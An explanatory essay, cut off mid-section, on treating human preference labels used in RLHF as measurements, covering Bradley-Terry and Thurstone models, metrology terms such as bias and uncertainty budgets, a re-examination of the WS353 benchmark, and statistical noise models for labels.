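# Human preference labels as measurements: repeatability, bias and uncertainty budgets

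## How preference labels are used in training, and the terms of measurement science

A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one answer from an AI model is better than another, or a score they give to a single answer. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers and train on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a refusal. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the intuition that RLHF works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

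In metrology, the science of measurement, anyone who reports a measurement must state which quantity was measured, how much repeated readings vary, what corrections were made and how much uncertainty remains, so that other people can rely on the result. Treating a preference label as a measurement means asking for the same information about a labeler's choice. This requires some knowledge of how the choice is used in training, and of terms that metrologists define more strictly than everyday speech does.

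### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model writes two answers, A and B. A labeler reads both and marks the better one. Labeling interfaces differ. In one that Anthropic used for an early version of its Claude models, the labeler held a conversation with the model, chose between two replies on an eight-point scale and could add notes. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the labeler cannot declare a tie. Ties are possible on a five-point scale and on Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of competing models. Other products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer.

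Most of this detail is lost before training. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on pairs of answers labelled only "chosen" and "rejected", so "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" get the same label.

The labeler also works under instructions, which companies normally keep private. In 2022, OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. They run to several pages and explain how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Instructions can also change during a project. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the goals and method, and they expect to discard a larger share of those early batches than of later ones. Each label that is kept records only that the labeler preferred answer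 A to answer B for a given prompt, and both answers may be wrong.

The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers usually fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

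P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is 77%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the recorded choice, which is 0.26 if the labeler chose A and 1.46 if the labeler chose B. An A label pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of size 0.23, and a B label pushes them together with a gradient of size 0.77. If 77 labelers out of 100 choose A, the pushes cancel and the difference stays at 1.2. A reward difference therefore expresses a split among choices as the logarithm of the odds, here ln(77/23).

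Most pairs in real datasets get one or a few labels, rather than 100, and the network's estimate for each pair draws on similar pairs. A score of 1.8 means nothing by itself, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities. *Reward Model Training Demo* illustrates this with a toy model.

In the last step, the developer has the language model answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the starting model. With the usual form of penalty, the best attainable model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model was equally likely to write A or B at the start, a β of 1 makes it write A 77% of the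 time, which matches the share of labelers who preferred A. With a β of 0.5 it writes A 92% of the time, and with a β of 0.1 it practically never writes B. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the labels, using the same Bradley-Terry formula.

The idea behind the formula is older than computing. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" for questions such as which of two crimes is more serious. Thurstone supposed that each item produces a momentary impression somewhere on a hidden scale, that these impressions scatter around the item's average in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that a person picks whichever item happens to land higher at that moment. The chance of choosing A is then

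P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the μ's are the two averages, the σ's in this formula are the spreads of the two impressions, and ρ is the correlation between them. In the simplest case the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, and after a change of scale the result is almost indistinguishable from Bradley and Terry's. A choice was thus already a noisy reading on an unseen scale, a century before anyone trained a chatbot on one.

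### Human labels beside AI judges and automatic checks

As of 2026, developers train models on feedback from two other sources as well as human labels. Where a program can check the answer, developers reward the model for passing the check, for example by solving a maths problem correctly, writing code that passes its tests, or writing a poem in which every sentence begins with the letter g. For other tasks, a second language model compares the two answers in place of a human labeler. Human data cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

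People still judge answers for which no check exists, either as paid labelers or as product users shown two replies side by side. They also write prompts and difficult tasks, which Lambert describes as the main other use of human data today. Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest companies' models comes from people and how much from AI. No open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, though NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Human comparisons are also sold for evaluation. Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

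### The terms of measurement, with a bracket on a balance

A technician weighs a steel bracket five times in ten minutes on the same balance and reads 250.3, 250.1, 250.4, 250.2 and 250.0 grams. The terms for describing these readings come mainly from two documents. OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) reproduces a text by a joint committee of eight international organizations. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the standard ISO 5725, sets out how to test a measurement method. A draft of the vocabulary's new edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to a vote in April 2026 and keeps the terms that follow.

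The *measurand* is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. A steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so if the measurand is its length at 20 °C, a reading taken in a warmer room needs a correction. The possible measurands for a preference label differ much more. The measurand might be this labeler's preference at this moment, the share of the model's users who would choose A, or the choice an expert would make after an hour of checking. One click can be a good measurement of the first and a poor measurement of the last. Any definition of a measurand also contains limited detail. OIML calls the resulting uncertainty *definitional uncertainty* and treats it as the smallest uncertainty that a measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice. An instruction to pick "the better answer" leaves a lot of definitional uncertainty if it doesn't specify whether accuracy matters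 more than tone.

People can rank the values of an *ordinal quantity* but cannot meaningfully add or subtract them, and unlike mass, such a quantity has no unit. One of OIML's examples is abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. The eight-point preference scale is also ordinal, since nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A *nominal property*, such as the colour of a paint sample, has no order. OIML excludes nominal properties from measurement, while the ISO/IEC draft covers them in a separate chapter and refers to their "examination". Labelers report at most an order, so the differences between reward scores come from the Bradley-Terry assumption.

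The bracket's five readings differ although the bracket has not changed. They average 250.2 g, with a standard deviation of 0.16 g. *Random error* is the part of the error that varies unpredictably between repeats, and *systematic error* is the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging reduces the random error. The standard deviation of the mean is 0.07 g for five readings and would be about 0.016 g for a hundred. But if the balance reads half a gram high because someone set its zero wrongly, every reading includes the extra half gram, and so does the average of a hundred readings.

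This offset is called *bias*. ISO defines it as the difference between the long-run average of the results and the true value, whereas OIML uses the word for an estimate of the systematic error. In labelling, a moment's inattention causes a random error. A habit of favouring the longer answer causes a systematic error, at least if length is not part of what the developer wants to measure. Collecting more labels from the same people measures that habit more precisely but does not remove its effect. Lambert warns that biases in the labels, including those related to length, flattery and formatting, can pass into the model.

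*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the procedure, operator, instrument and place stay the same and little time passes. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when operators, instruments and places differ. ISO treats the two as extremes, with results scattering least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions. Results from the same operator a month later would fall in between. The technician's five readings test repeatability, and sending the bracket to six laboratories would test reproducibility. For preference labels, a repeatability study needs one labeler to judge the same pair twice under the same instructions, while agreement between two different labelers is a measure of reproducibility. ISO also requires the repeated results to be independent, which is harder to arrange with a person, who may remember the first answer, than with a balance.

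ISO 5725 describes a single result as y = m + B + e, where m is the general mean over all laboratories, B is the standing offset of one laboratory and e is the random error of one reading. If labelers take the place of laboratories, B is one labeler's lasting inclination, which is a systematic error within that labeler's own work. Across a large pool of labelers, B varies from person to person and much of it averages out. A bias shared by the whole pool does not average out, because it is part of m, and comparing the labelers with one another will not reveal it. The variances of B and e are *variance components*, the parts of the total variation that come from separate sources, and their sum is the reproducibility variance.

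That equation requires results on a continuous scale. ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) provides counterparts for results with only two possible values. *Accordance* is the probability that two results from the same laboratory are identical, and *concordance* is the probability that two results from different laboratories are. Suppose two labelers judge the wine-stain answers repeatedly, and one picks A 90% of the time while the other picks it 30% of the time. Two choices by the first labeler match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two by the second with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so the average accordance is 0.70. A choice by one matches a choice by the other with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Labelers who tossed coins would score 0.5 on both measures. Analysts therefore often report a *kappa coefficient*,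 which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the difference by the largest possible gain over chance.

*Calibration* means comparing an instrument's readings with a reference and using the comparison to correct later readings. The technician puts a reference mass with a certified value of 250.0 g on the balance, and it reads 250.5 g on average. The correction is therefore −0.5 g, which makes the bracket's corrected reading 249.7 g. Where no certified value exists, ISO accepts a theoretical value or a consensus from collaborative experiments, and failing those, the mean of a specified population of measurements. A labeling project might use as its reference a set of pairs on which a panel of experts had already agreed. The word is also used in two other ways. A reward model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, labelers choose A in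 about 77% of the cases where the model assigns A a probability of 77%. Buyers of labels also use "calibration" for the first weeks of a contract, when they and the vendor are still settling the task.

Error is the difference between the result and the true value, and nobody can say exactly how large it is without a comparison with a known reference. *Uncertainty* describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the available information. A *standard uncertainty* expresses that spread as a standard deviation. The bracket's mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.07 g, calculated from the scatter of five readings. OIML calls this a Type A evaluation because it uses the statistics of repeated results. A Type B evaluation uses any other source, such as a certificate, a published value or experience.

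Likewise, the share of 77 choices out of 100 has a standard uncertainty of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 100), or 0.042, which amounts to about 0.24 on the reward difference of 1.2. This holds only if the choices are independent. If the labelers came from a few teams that had trained together, their choices would probably resemble one another and the variance would be larger. The *design effect* is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance under simple random sampling.

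An *uncertainty budget* lists each known component of the uncertainty, its size, how it was evaluated and how it combines with the others. The components combine as variances, with an allowance for any correlation. The bracket's budget would include the scatter of the readings, the uncertainty stated on the reference mass's certificate and the uncertainty of the half-gram correction. A budget for the share of people who prefer A might include the choice of labelers, their inconsistency from one occasion to the next, the wording of the instructions and any correction the analyst made for length.

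### Reliability and validity

Psychologists, who have long measured attitudes and abilities without anything like a reference mass, use two more terms. *Reliability* is consistency, and roughly combines repeatability and reproducibility. *Validity* is whether a result reflects what it is supposed to measure. A good balance gives reliable masses, but a customer who wants to know what load the bracket will bear learns little from its mass, however precisely it is measured. The OIML term nearest to validity is *validation*, a check that a procedure meets requirements adequate for its intended use. For example, a laboratory with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may validate it for human serum too.

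Labelers who always prefer the more confident answer produce very reliable labels, but whether those labels are valid depends on the measurand. They are valid if the developer wants to know which answer people pick, because the preference for confidence is part of the measurand. If the developer wants to know which answer is correct, that preference is a source of bias, and on topics where confidence has little to do with correctness, the labels hardly measure it.

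## The view that a labeling task is a measuring instrument

On this view, the instrument is the whole task, including the labelers, the instructions, the screen, the order of the items and the rule for combining answers. Changing any of these makes a new instrument, whose readings need checking again. A developer who reports a result based on labels should therefore also report the instrument's characteristics, as an engineer does when reporting a reading from a gauge.

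The strongest reason for the view is that developers already use labels as measurements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes standard RLHF as assuming that, for each pair of answers, there is a stable probability of people preferring one to the other, and as treating disagreement between labelers as noise around that value. Anyone who pools labels to estimate such a value is measuring it. If they don't know how much the estimate would change if the labeling were repeated, they can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to who happened to do the labeling.

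Barney and Fisher (2017) made an early call to bring metrology to AI safety in *Avoiding AI Armageddon with metrologically-oriented psychometrics*. They proposed measuring AI developers, with adaptive tests of moral reasoning for computer scientists and similar instruments for teams and whole organizations. They acknowledged that they had not tried the approach in any organization building AI. They do not discuss labels, but their claim that psychological tests can meet metrological standards is relevant to labeling.

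### A word-similarity benchmark examined as an instrument

*Metrology for AI*, by three researchers at Google (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019), was the first paper to set out this view for human-labelled data with a worked example. They complained that researchers routinely compare two AI systems on a dataset of human judgments without asking whether the difference is large enough for that dataset to detect. Their example was WS353, a dataset cited more than 1,500 times, in which people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of English words from 0 to 10, with 13 to 16 ratings per pair. Researchers usually scored a program on WS353 by the rank correlation between its similarity figures and the average human ratings, where 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order.

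Welty and colleagues first wrote down the measurement procedure, including details that the benchmark's users had ignored. For example, the order of the items is part of the instrument, because a rater who has just seen "professor–botanist" might rate "professor–cucumber" differently from one who has just seen "money–laundering". The researchers found only one true value, for the control pair "tiger–tiger". Even the lowest-rated pair, "king–cabbage", could not supply another, because the combination is familiar to readers of Lewis Carroll. They rejected the common practice of treating the raters' average as the truth. Without true values for the other pairs, they could not calculate accuracy, so they could assess only precision.

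Welty and colleagues first reported Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.59, so the raters disagreed about 41% as much as chance would produce. Linguists usually want at least 0.6 before they publish. Welty and colleagues treated alpha as a measure of repeatability, but in ISO's terms it is closer to reproducibility because it compares different people. Each rater judged each pair once, except for "money–cash", which was repeated.

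Next they calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each word pair. It averaged 1.7 points on the ten-point scale and was between 1.16 and 2.24 for about two-thirds of the pairs. Individual ratings for "precedent–antecedent" ranged from 0 to 9.5, with an average of 6.04. They called WS353 a low-precision instrument and its rank order nearly meaningless. The second judgment is too harsh, because users of the benchmark rely on average ratings. With 13 raters and a standard deviation of 1.7, the standard uncertainty of an average is 1.7/√13, or about 0.47 points.

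Then they ran the task again on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with the original guidelines and 50 new raters who together supplied 13 ratings per pair. The new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones. If individual scatter were the only difference between the two panels, an alpha of 0.59 would imply a correlation of roughly 0.95, so something else had changed as well. Part of it was the world. The average for "Arafat–peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, and the standard deviation for "Maradona–football" rose from 1.13 to 3.56. For those pairs the measurand had moved, and no improvement to the instrument would have brought the old readings back. (Researchers later developed a statistic for comparing such re-runs, cross-replication reliability.)

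The *resolution* of an instrument is the smallest change it can register. To estimate it for WS353, Welty and colleagues built a second instrument. They drew 200 pairs of word pairs and asked 13 raters about each, having them choose the more similar word pair or say the two were equally similar. These answers have the same form as preference labels with ties allowed. For "baseball–season" against "media–gain", whose WS353 averages differ by 3.09, 92% chose the first. For "computer–keyboard" against "planet–sun", whose averages differ by 0.4, 80% declared a tie. Welty and colleagues then set a minimum difference in WS353 averages, counted only the comparisons above it, and raised it until the two instruments agreed 95% of the time. They reached that level at 1.8 points. About 46% of all the differences between word pairs in WS353 are smaller than that.

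Finally, they took four published systems and correlated each one's output with each rater separately.

| System | Original averages | Mean over single raters | First re-run | Second re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.498 | 0.643 | 0.563 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.519 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.544 | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.562 | 0.748 | 0.670 |

Each system's correlations with individual raters had a standard deviation above 0.1, which was larger than any difference between the systems' mean correlations. Tests on all six pairs of systems gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72, and Welty and colleagues concluded that WS353 was not precise enough to distinguish the four systems.

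That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Their t-values match a test for unrelated groups of raters, whereas the same raters stood behind all four sets of correlations. An erratic rater drags down every system at once, and a test on the differences within each rater would have removed that shared scatter. The re-runs also point the other way, since the four systems finished in the same order every time. If rater noise alone had separated them and all 24 possible orders were equally likely, two re-runs would both have repeated the original order about once in 576 attempts. (All three runs used the same words, so the order might still change with other words.)

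A different calculation supports their doubts better. When they correlated the distances between word pairs instead of the ranks, CLEAR beat CLEAR+TSA by 0.742 to 0.651. The winner therefore depended on the rule for combining the ratings, and adding raters would not settle that. Comparing scores across panels is also risky. In the table, ESA with the original raters outscores CLEAR+TSA with the second new panel. A balance with its zero set wrong still gives the right difference between two brackets weighed on it. Likewise, a developer can more reliably compare two models using the same labelers than compare this month's score with last year's.

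### Splitting the error in a label

A standard deviation of 1.7 doesn't reveal whether the word pair was confusing, the raters had different habits or somebody was tired. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrowed a model from psychology and survey research to separate these causes. For labeler i, item j and occasion t, their model adds four terms on a hidden scale:

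T_j + d_j + b_i + s_ijt

T_j is the true value for the item, d_j is the item's difficulty, b_i is the labeler's stable tendency, and s_ijt is situational noise, such as fatigue or distraction. An S-shaped curve turns the sum into the probability of a correct label. b_i and s_ijt correspond to B and e in ISO's equation, which has no term for item difficulty.

Suppose labelers must mark claims as true or false. A labeler without medical knowledge who twice marks "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" as false shows a stable tendency. A labeler who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time and false another shows situational noise. Distinguishing a stable tendency from situational noise requires repeated judgments by the same person. T_j and d_j are harder to separate without an outside reference, because both belong to the item.

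This model assumes that each item has one truth. In a second version, Chew and colleagues replace T_j with T_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is labeler i's lasting interpretation of item j. Suppose one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. At least one of them is wrong in the shared-truth version, but both can be right in the individual-truth version, where an error is a label that doesn't match the labeler's own view.

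They tried both versions on VariErr, a dataset of 500 items in which four labelers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which.

When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, errors varied more with the item than with the labeler or the occasion. The odds of an error were about 2.1 times as high for an item one standard deviation harder than average, 1.35 times as high for a labeler one standard deviation more error-prone, and 1.25 times as high for an occasion one standard deviation worse. Surface features such as sentence length explained almost none of the variation among items. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error, but that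 figure is partly circular because the ambiguity measure came from the labeling patterns themselves.

Under the other definition, an error was a label that the labeler later rejected. Items now hardly differed in their odds of an error, while a labeler one standard deviation more error-prone than average had 3.3 times the average labeler's odds. The odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for clear ones. Labelers mostly stood by their reading of an ambiguous sentence, even when others had read it differently.

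A third model estimated what affects whether one labeler, acting as judge, accepts another's label. The typical acceptance rate was about 90%. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between combinations of judge and labeler, and 0.02 between the original labelers. If truths were individual, Chew and colleagues expected the labeler and judge–labeler variances to be far larger than the item variance. Both were smaller, so their own criterion doesn't support their conclusion that individual truths describe the task better than a shared one. The large variance between judges may only mean that some judges are stricter. The data, from four people and one task, fit a mixture of individual and shared truths, which is also what Chew and colleagues expect of most labeling tasks.

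For preference labels, the contrast between the two definitions of error matters more than the verdict. A pair of chatbot answers seldom has a known correct choice, so error has to mean disagreement with other people or with the labeler's own later judgment. On the same 500 items, most of the variation came from the items under one definition, and nearly all of it came from the labelers under the other. A developer has to decide what the labels should measure before asking where the error comes from. The developer then needs several people to judge the same pairs more than once, because one label per pair isn't enough to estimate any of these components of variation.

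### Agreement and validity

Most labeling projects check quality by calculating agreement between labelers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that agreement is the wrong test, because labelers can agree while misreading the concept in the same way. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the same reasoning to RLHF and put validity ahead of the question of how to combine labels.

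One interviewee's project shows how pursuing agreement can damage a measurement. The team was marking trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualized a woman. Because lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting one another, the researchers disagreed on whether an exchange counted once or three times. They switched to longer passages, expecting agreement to rise, but this hid how often a remark was repeated. A jury may take more from a remark it hears five times than from one it hears once. Welty and colleagues had similarly warned that tuning guidelines for agreement can hide disagreements worth seeing.

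Harvey and colleagues trace labeling problems to five sources, each with its own repair. Here they are with examples from preference labeling.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeler does not follow the instructions | A tired labeler reads only answer A | Retrain or remove the labeler |
| Ambiguity | The instructions leave something out | Nothing says whether accuracy outranks tone | Rewrite the instructions |
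| Impossibility | The item leaves something out | The prompt refers to a file the labeler can't open | Repair or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The choice depends on personal values or beliefs | Labelers differ on how blunt medical advice should be | Refine the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of labeler gave the label | A contractor submits a chatbot's choice | Filter the labelers |

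All five can produce the same low agreement score. Some managers assume the first and refuse to pay the labelers, but if the instructions were at fault, replacement labelers will disagree just as much. The fourth row needs a qualification for preference labels. If the measurand is what people themselves prefer, instructions that remove the disagreement also remove some of the information the developer wanted. Harvey and colleagues concede in a footnote that agreement may mean little for tasks based on preference.

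They also propose several checks on validity. *Content validity* is whether the task covers the whole concept, and *convergent validity* is whether the labels correlate with other sound measures of related concepts. *Discriminant validity* is whether the labels are free of information they shouldn't carry. For some widely used language-understanding benchmarks, for instance, researchers could predict from an example which worker had written it. *Predictive validity* is whether the labels predict something relevant, and a few interviewees thought an accurate model trained on the labels was enough to prove this. That would be a poor test for a reward model, because a network can learn a bias that all the labelers share as accurately as it learns their preferences.

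### Whether a choice is a quantity

A metrologist might object that labeling is not measurement. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, the official definition from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes measurement as a process of obtaining "quantity values", which excludes nominal properties. A click on answer A has no size or unit. On this objection, labeling is closer to sorting paint by colour, and talking about its uncertainty gives it the prestige of physics without justification.

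One reply is to take a proportion as the measurand. JCGM also notes that measurement implies comparing quantities or counting entities, and the share of a defined population that would choose A is a ratio of two counts. A single label is then a very rough reading of that share. If the share is 77%, each reading is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.42. However, a proportion doesn't show whether labelers are undecided or disagree with each other. Twenty undecided labelers would give 50%, as would ten firm supporters of A and ten of B, and only repeated judgments would distinguish the two groups.

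The other reply is to measure a position on a hidden scale, as Thurstone did. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) summarizes the theory behind this. Measuring means assigning numbers to things so that the numbers preserve the order people put them in. Whether a meaningful scale exists depends on conditions that the data may not meet. One condition is transitivity, which means that people who prefer A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the differences between its scores to add up. If 77% choose A over B and 77% choose B over C, then about 92% should choose A over C. If a large sample gives 70%, the labels don't fit on a single Bradley-Terry scale.

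Psychologists routinely do this with Georg Rasch's model, which Barney and Fisher also rely on. In the model, the probability that a person answers a test question correctly is the logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two answers. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* presents the model as the way to turn ordinal counts into measures on a linear scale, with fit statistics to show where the data depart from the model. Leslie Pendrill, a former chair of the European association of national metrology institutes, has called it "a specifically metrological approach to human-based measurement".

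So the objection applies to much ordinary practice, though not to a well-designed study. A reward model trained on a dataset with two answers per prompt and one label per pair still gives each answer a score, but nobody can use that dataset to check whether the answers to a prompt lie on one scale, because the check requires at least three answers to the same prompt.

Metrologists disagree about whether measurement includes nominal properties. When the committee preparing the new edition of the vocabulary asked its member organizations, their answers diverged sharply, according to the 2023 draft by OIML and its partners. The drafters kept "measurement" for quantities but widened "metrology" to cover both quantities and nominal properties. The ISO/IEC draft has entries for the uncertainty, calibration and traceability of an "examination", the term it uses for nominal properties. JCGM's *28th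 Meeting* (2026) reports that at a workshop in November 2025 the committee's uncertainty group noted the relevance of uncertainty to classification and examination by AI. Even if labeling is examination rather than measurement, its results would still need an uncertainty.

### Copying human reports of heat

A deeper objection comes from *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI alignment research site. The post is about tools for understanding how neural networks work internally, but its argument fits reward models closely. A thermometer could be built by having many people stick a finger into things and report how hot they feel, then training a network to reproduce the reports. It would be far less useful to science than a real thermometer.

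The post identifies two properties of a real thermometer. Its output is a single number whose meaning everyone understands, and that number predicts events beyond anyone's sensations. If one object reads hotter than another and the two touch, the first cools and the second warms. Finding such a regularity takes scientific insight, which copying people's reports doesn't supply. A reward model also returns a single number, but the standard test is whether that number predicts further choices by similar labelers.

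One commenter replied that this depends on what one wants to measure. A finger is probably a good instrument, in this view, for *perceived* temperature, which depends on the person as well as the object. If something exists only in people's heads, one has to ask them, and their reports may be the most valid measure available. The reports are noisy, but so is every instrument, and many people's judgments can be both consistent and precise. Another commenter answered that it is very unclear what human reports measure. People base them on the information and purposes they normally have, and without a theory of how that works, nobody knows under which kinds of deception the reports would remain accurate. Training a network to imitate the reports adds another possible source of error.

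The first commenter's reply holds only when the measurand is people's preference. A reward model trained on labels for advice about wine stains can predict which advice people will like. Someone has to test the advice on stained clothes to find out whether higher-scoring advice also removes stains better.

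## The view that labels are noisy votes and a better noise model is enough

Machine-learning researchers usually deal with unreliable labels through statistics rather than metrology. In their view, each pair of answers has a right label, some recorded labels are wrong, and a suitable formula and enough data can correct for the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes labelers who disagree, make mistakes and sometimes mark the worse answer as the better one, and puts most real noise at 5% to 20% of labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a description of what people really intend, and attributes the noise mostly to outside causes such as distraction or tampering.

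This view is closer to the measurement view than it may sound. The manual for Stan, a language for statistical modelling, calls the classic model of labeler error a "noisy-measurement model". The two sides disagree about what a developer has to collect. If a noise model is enough, the developer can use the labels it already has and buy more, without repeat judgments, reference items or a study of the instructions.

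### Random flips

The simplest noise model supposes that a labeler's intended choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that something then reverses the recorded label with a fixed probability e, whatever the answers contain. If d is the true difference between the two scores, then

P(label A) = (1 − e) σ(d) + e σ(−d) = e + (1 − 2e) σ(d)

If e = 0.1 and d = 2, random flips reduce the share of labels favouring A from 88% to about 80%. A reward model fitted without accounting for the flips will therefore have a gap of ln(0.805/0.195), or about 1.42, instead of 2. This gap is too small but still positive, so A still ranks above B. The same is true of every other pair as long as e is below one half. Given enough labels, someone who only wants to know which answer is better can ignore random flips.

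Flips distort the sizes of the gaps more than the order. With 10% flips, the share of A labels can never exceed 90%, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 9, or 2.20. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the fitted gaps will be 1.42 for each of those pairs but only 2.05 between A and C, so the labels fail the check that differences add up even though the underlying preferences pass it. Anyone who knows the flip rate e can correct the share of A labels by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e, which turns 80.5% back into 88%.

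### Voting, and weighting the voters

When several people label the same pair, a majority vote removes much of the error. Suppose five labelers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 94%. With eleven labelers, the majority is right almost 99% of the time. A group of inexpensive labelers can therefore be more accurate than an expert who is right 90% of the time.

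A plain vote gives a careless labeler the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do better when nobody has the right answers. Their problem was the compiling of patient records, in which the patient's "true" response may be unavailable. The procedure, which labeling companies such as Toloka now offer as software, goes like this:

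1. Guess each item's true label, usually from the majority vote, and write the guess as a probability.
2. Treat those probabilities as the truth, and work out how often each labeler gives each label to items of each true class. This yields an error table for every labeler and an estimate of how common each class is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each item's true label by Bayes' rule, so that labels from reliable people count for more.
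4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Labelers' accuracy can be estimated without an answer key from how often they agree with each other. Suppose each labeler errs equally often on both classes, and let c = 2a − 1 for a labeler who is right with probability a, so that c is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one who guesses at random. Two labelers with independent errors then agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2. If labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and labeler 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for labeler 2 and 70% for labeler 3.

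Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the method also depends on the assumption that labelers are right more often than wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) warn in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that with too many adversarial labelers the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

They also give an example in which the majority label is probably wrong. Two labelers choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two mistake category 2 for category 1 40% and 30% of the time, while the third mistakes category 1 for category 2 only 10% of the time. Category 2 is also four times as common. Under the model, the probability of category 1 is 11%. It would be only 34% if the categories were equally common.

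Passonneau and Carpenter then used the method on a real task, in which online workers marked the sense of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 labels per sentence. Most sentences received a highly certain label, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as those produced the conventional way. The noise-model approach has worked well on tasks like this one, where each item gets many labels and annotators choose from definitions.

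Noisy votes can also come from simple rules instead of people. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) combined rules such as "choose the longer answer" and "choose the answer with fewer offensive words". On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, each rule matched the human choice only 52% to 60% of the time. Labels from the combined rules still improved reward models that had little human data, though they helped less where human labels were plentiful.

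### Training that corrects for flips

Preference datasets often have one label per pair, which leaves no vote to count. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the training penalty instead. (DPO is short for direct preference optimization.) Let L_A be the ordinary penalty when the label is A, and L_B the penalty when it is B. For a recorded label of A, their method uses

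[(1 − e) L_A − e L_B] / (1 − 2e)

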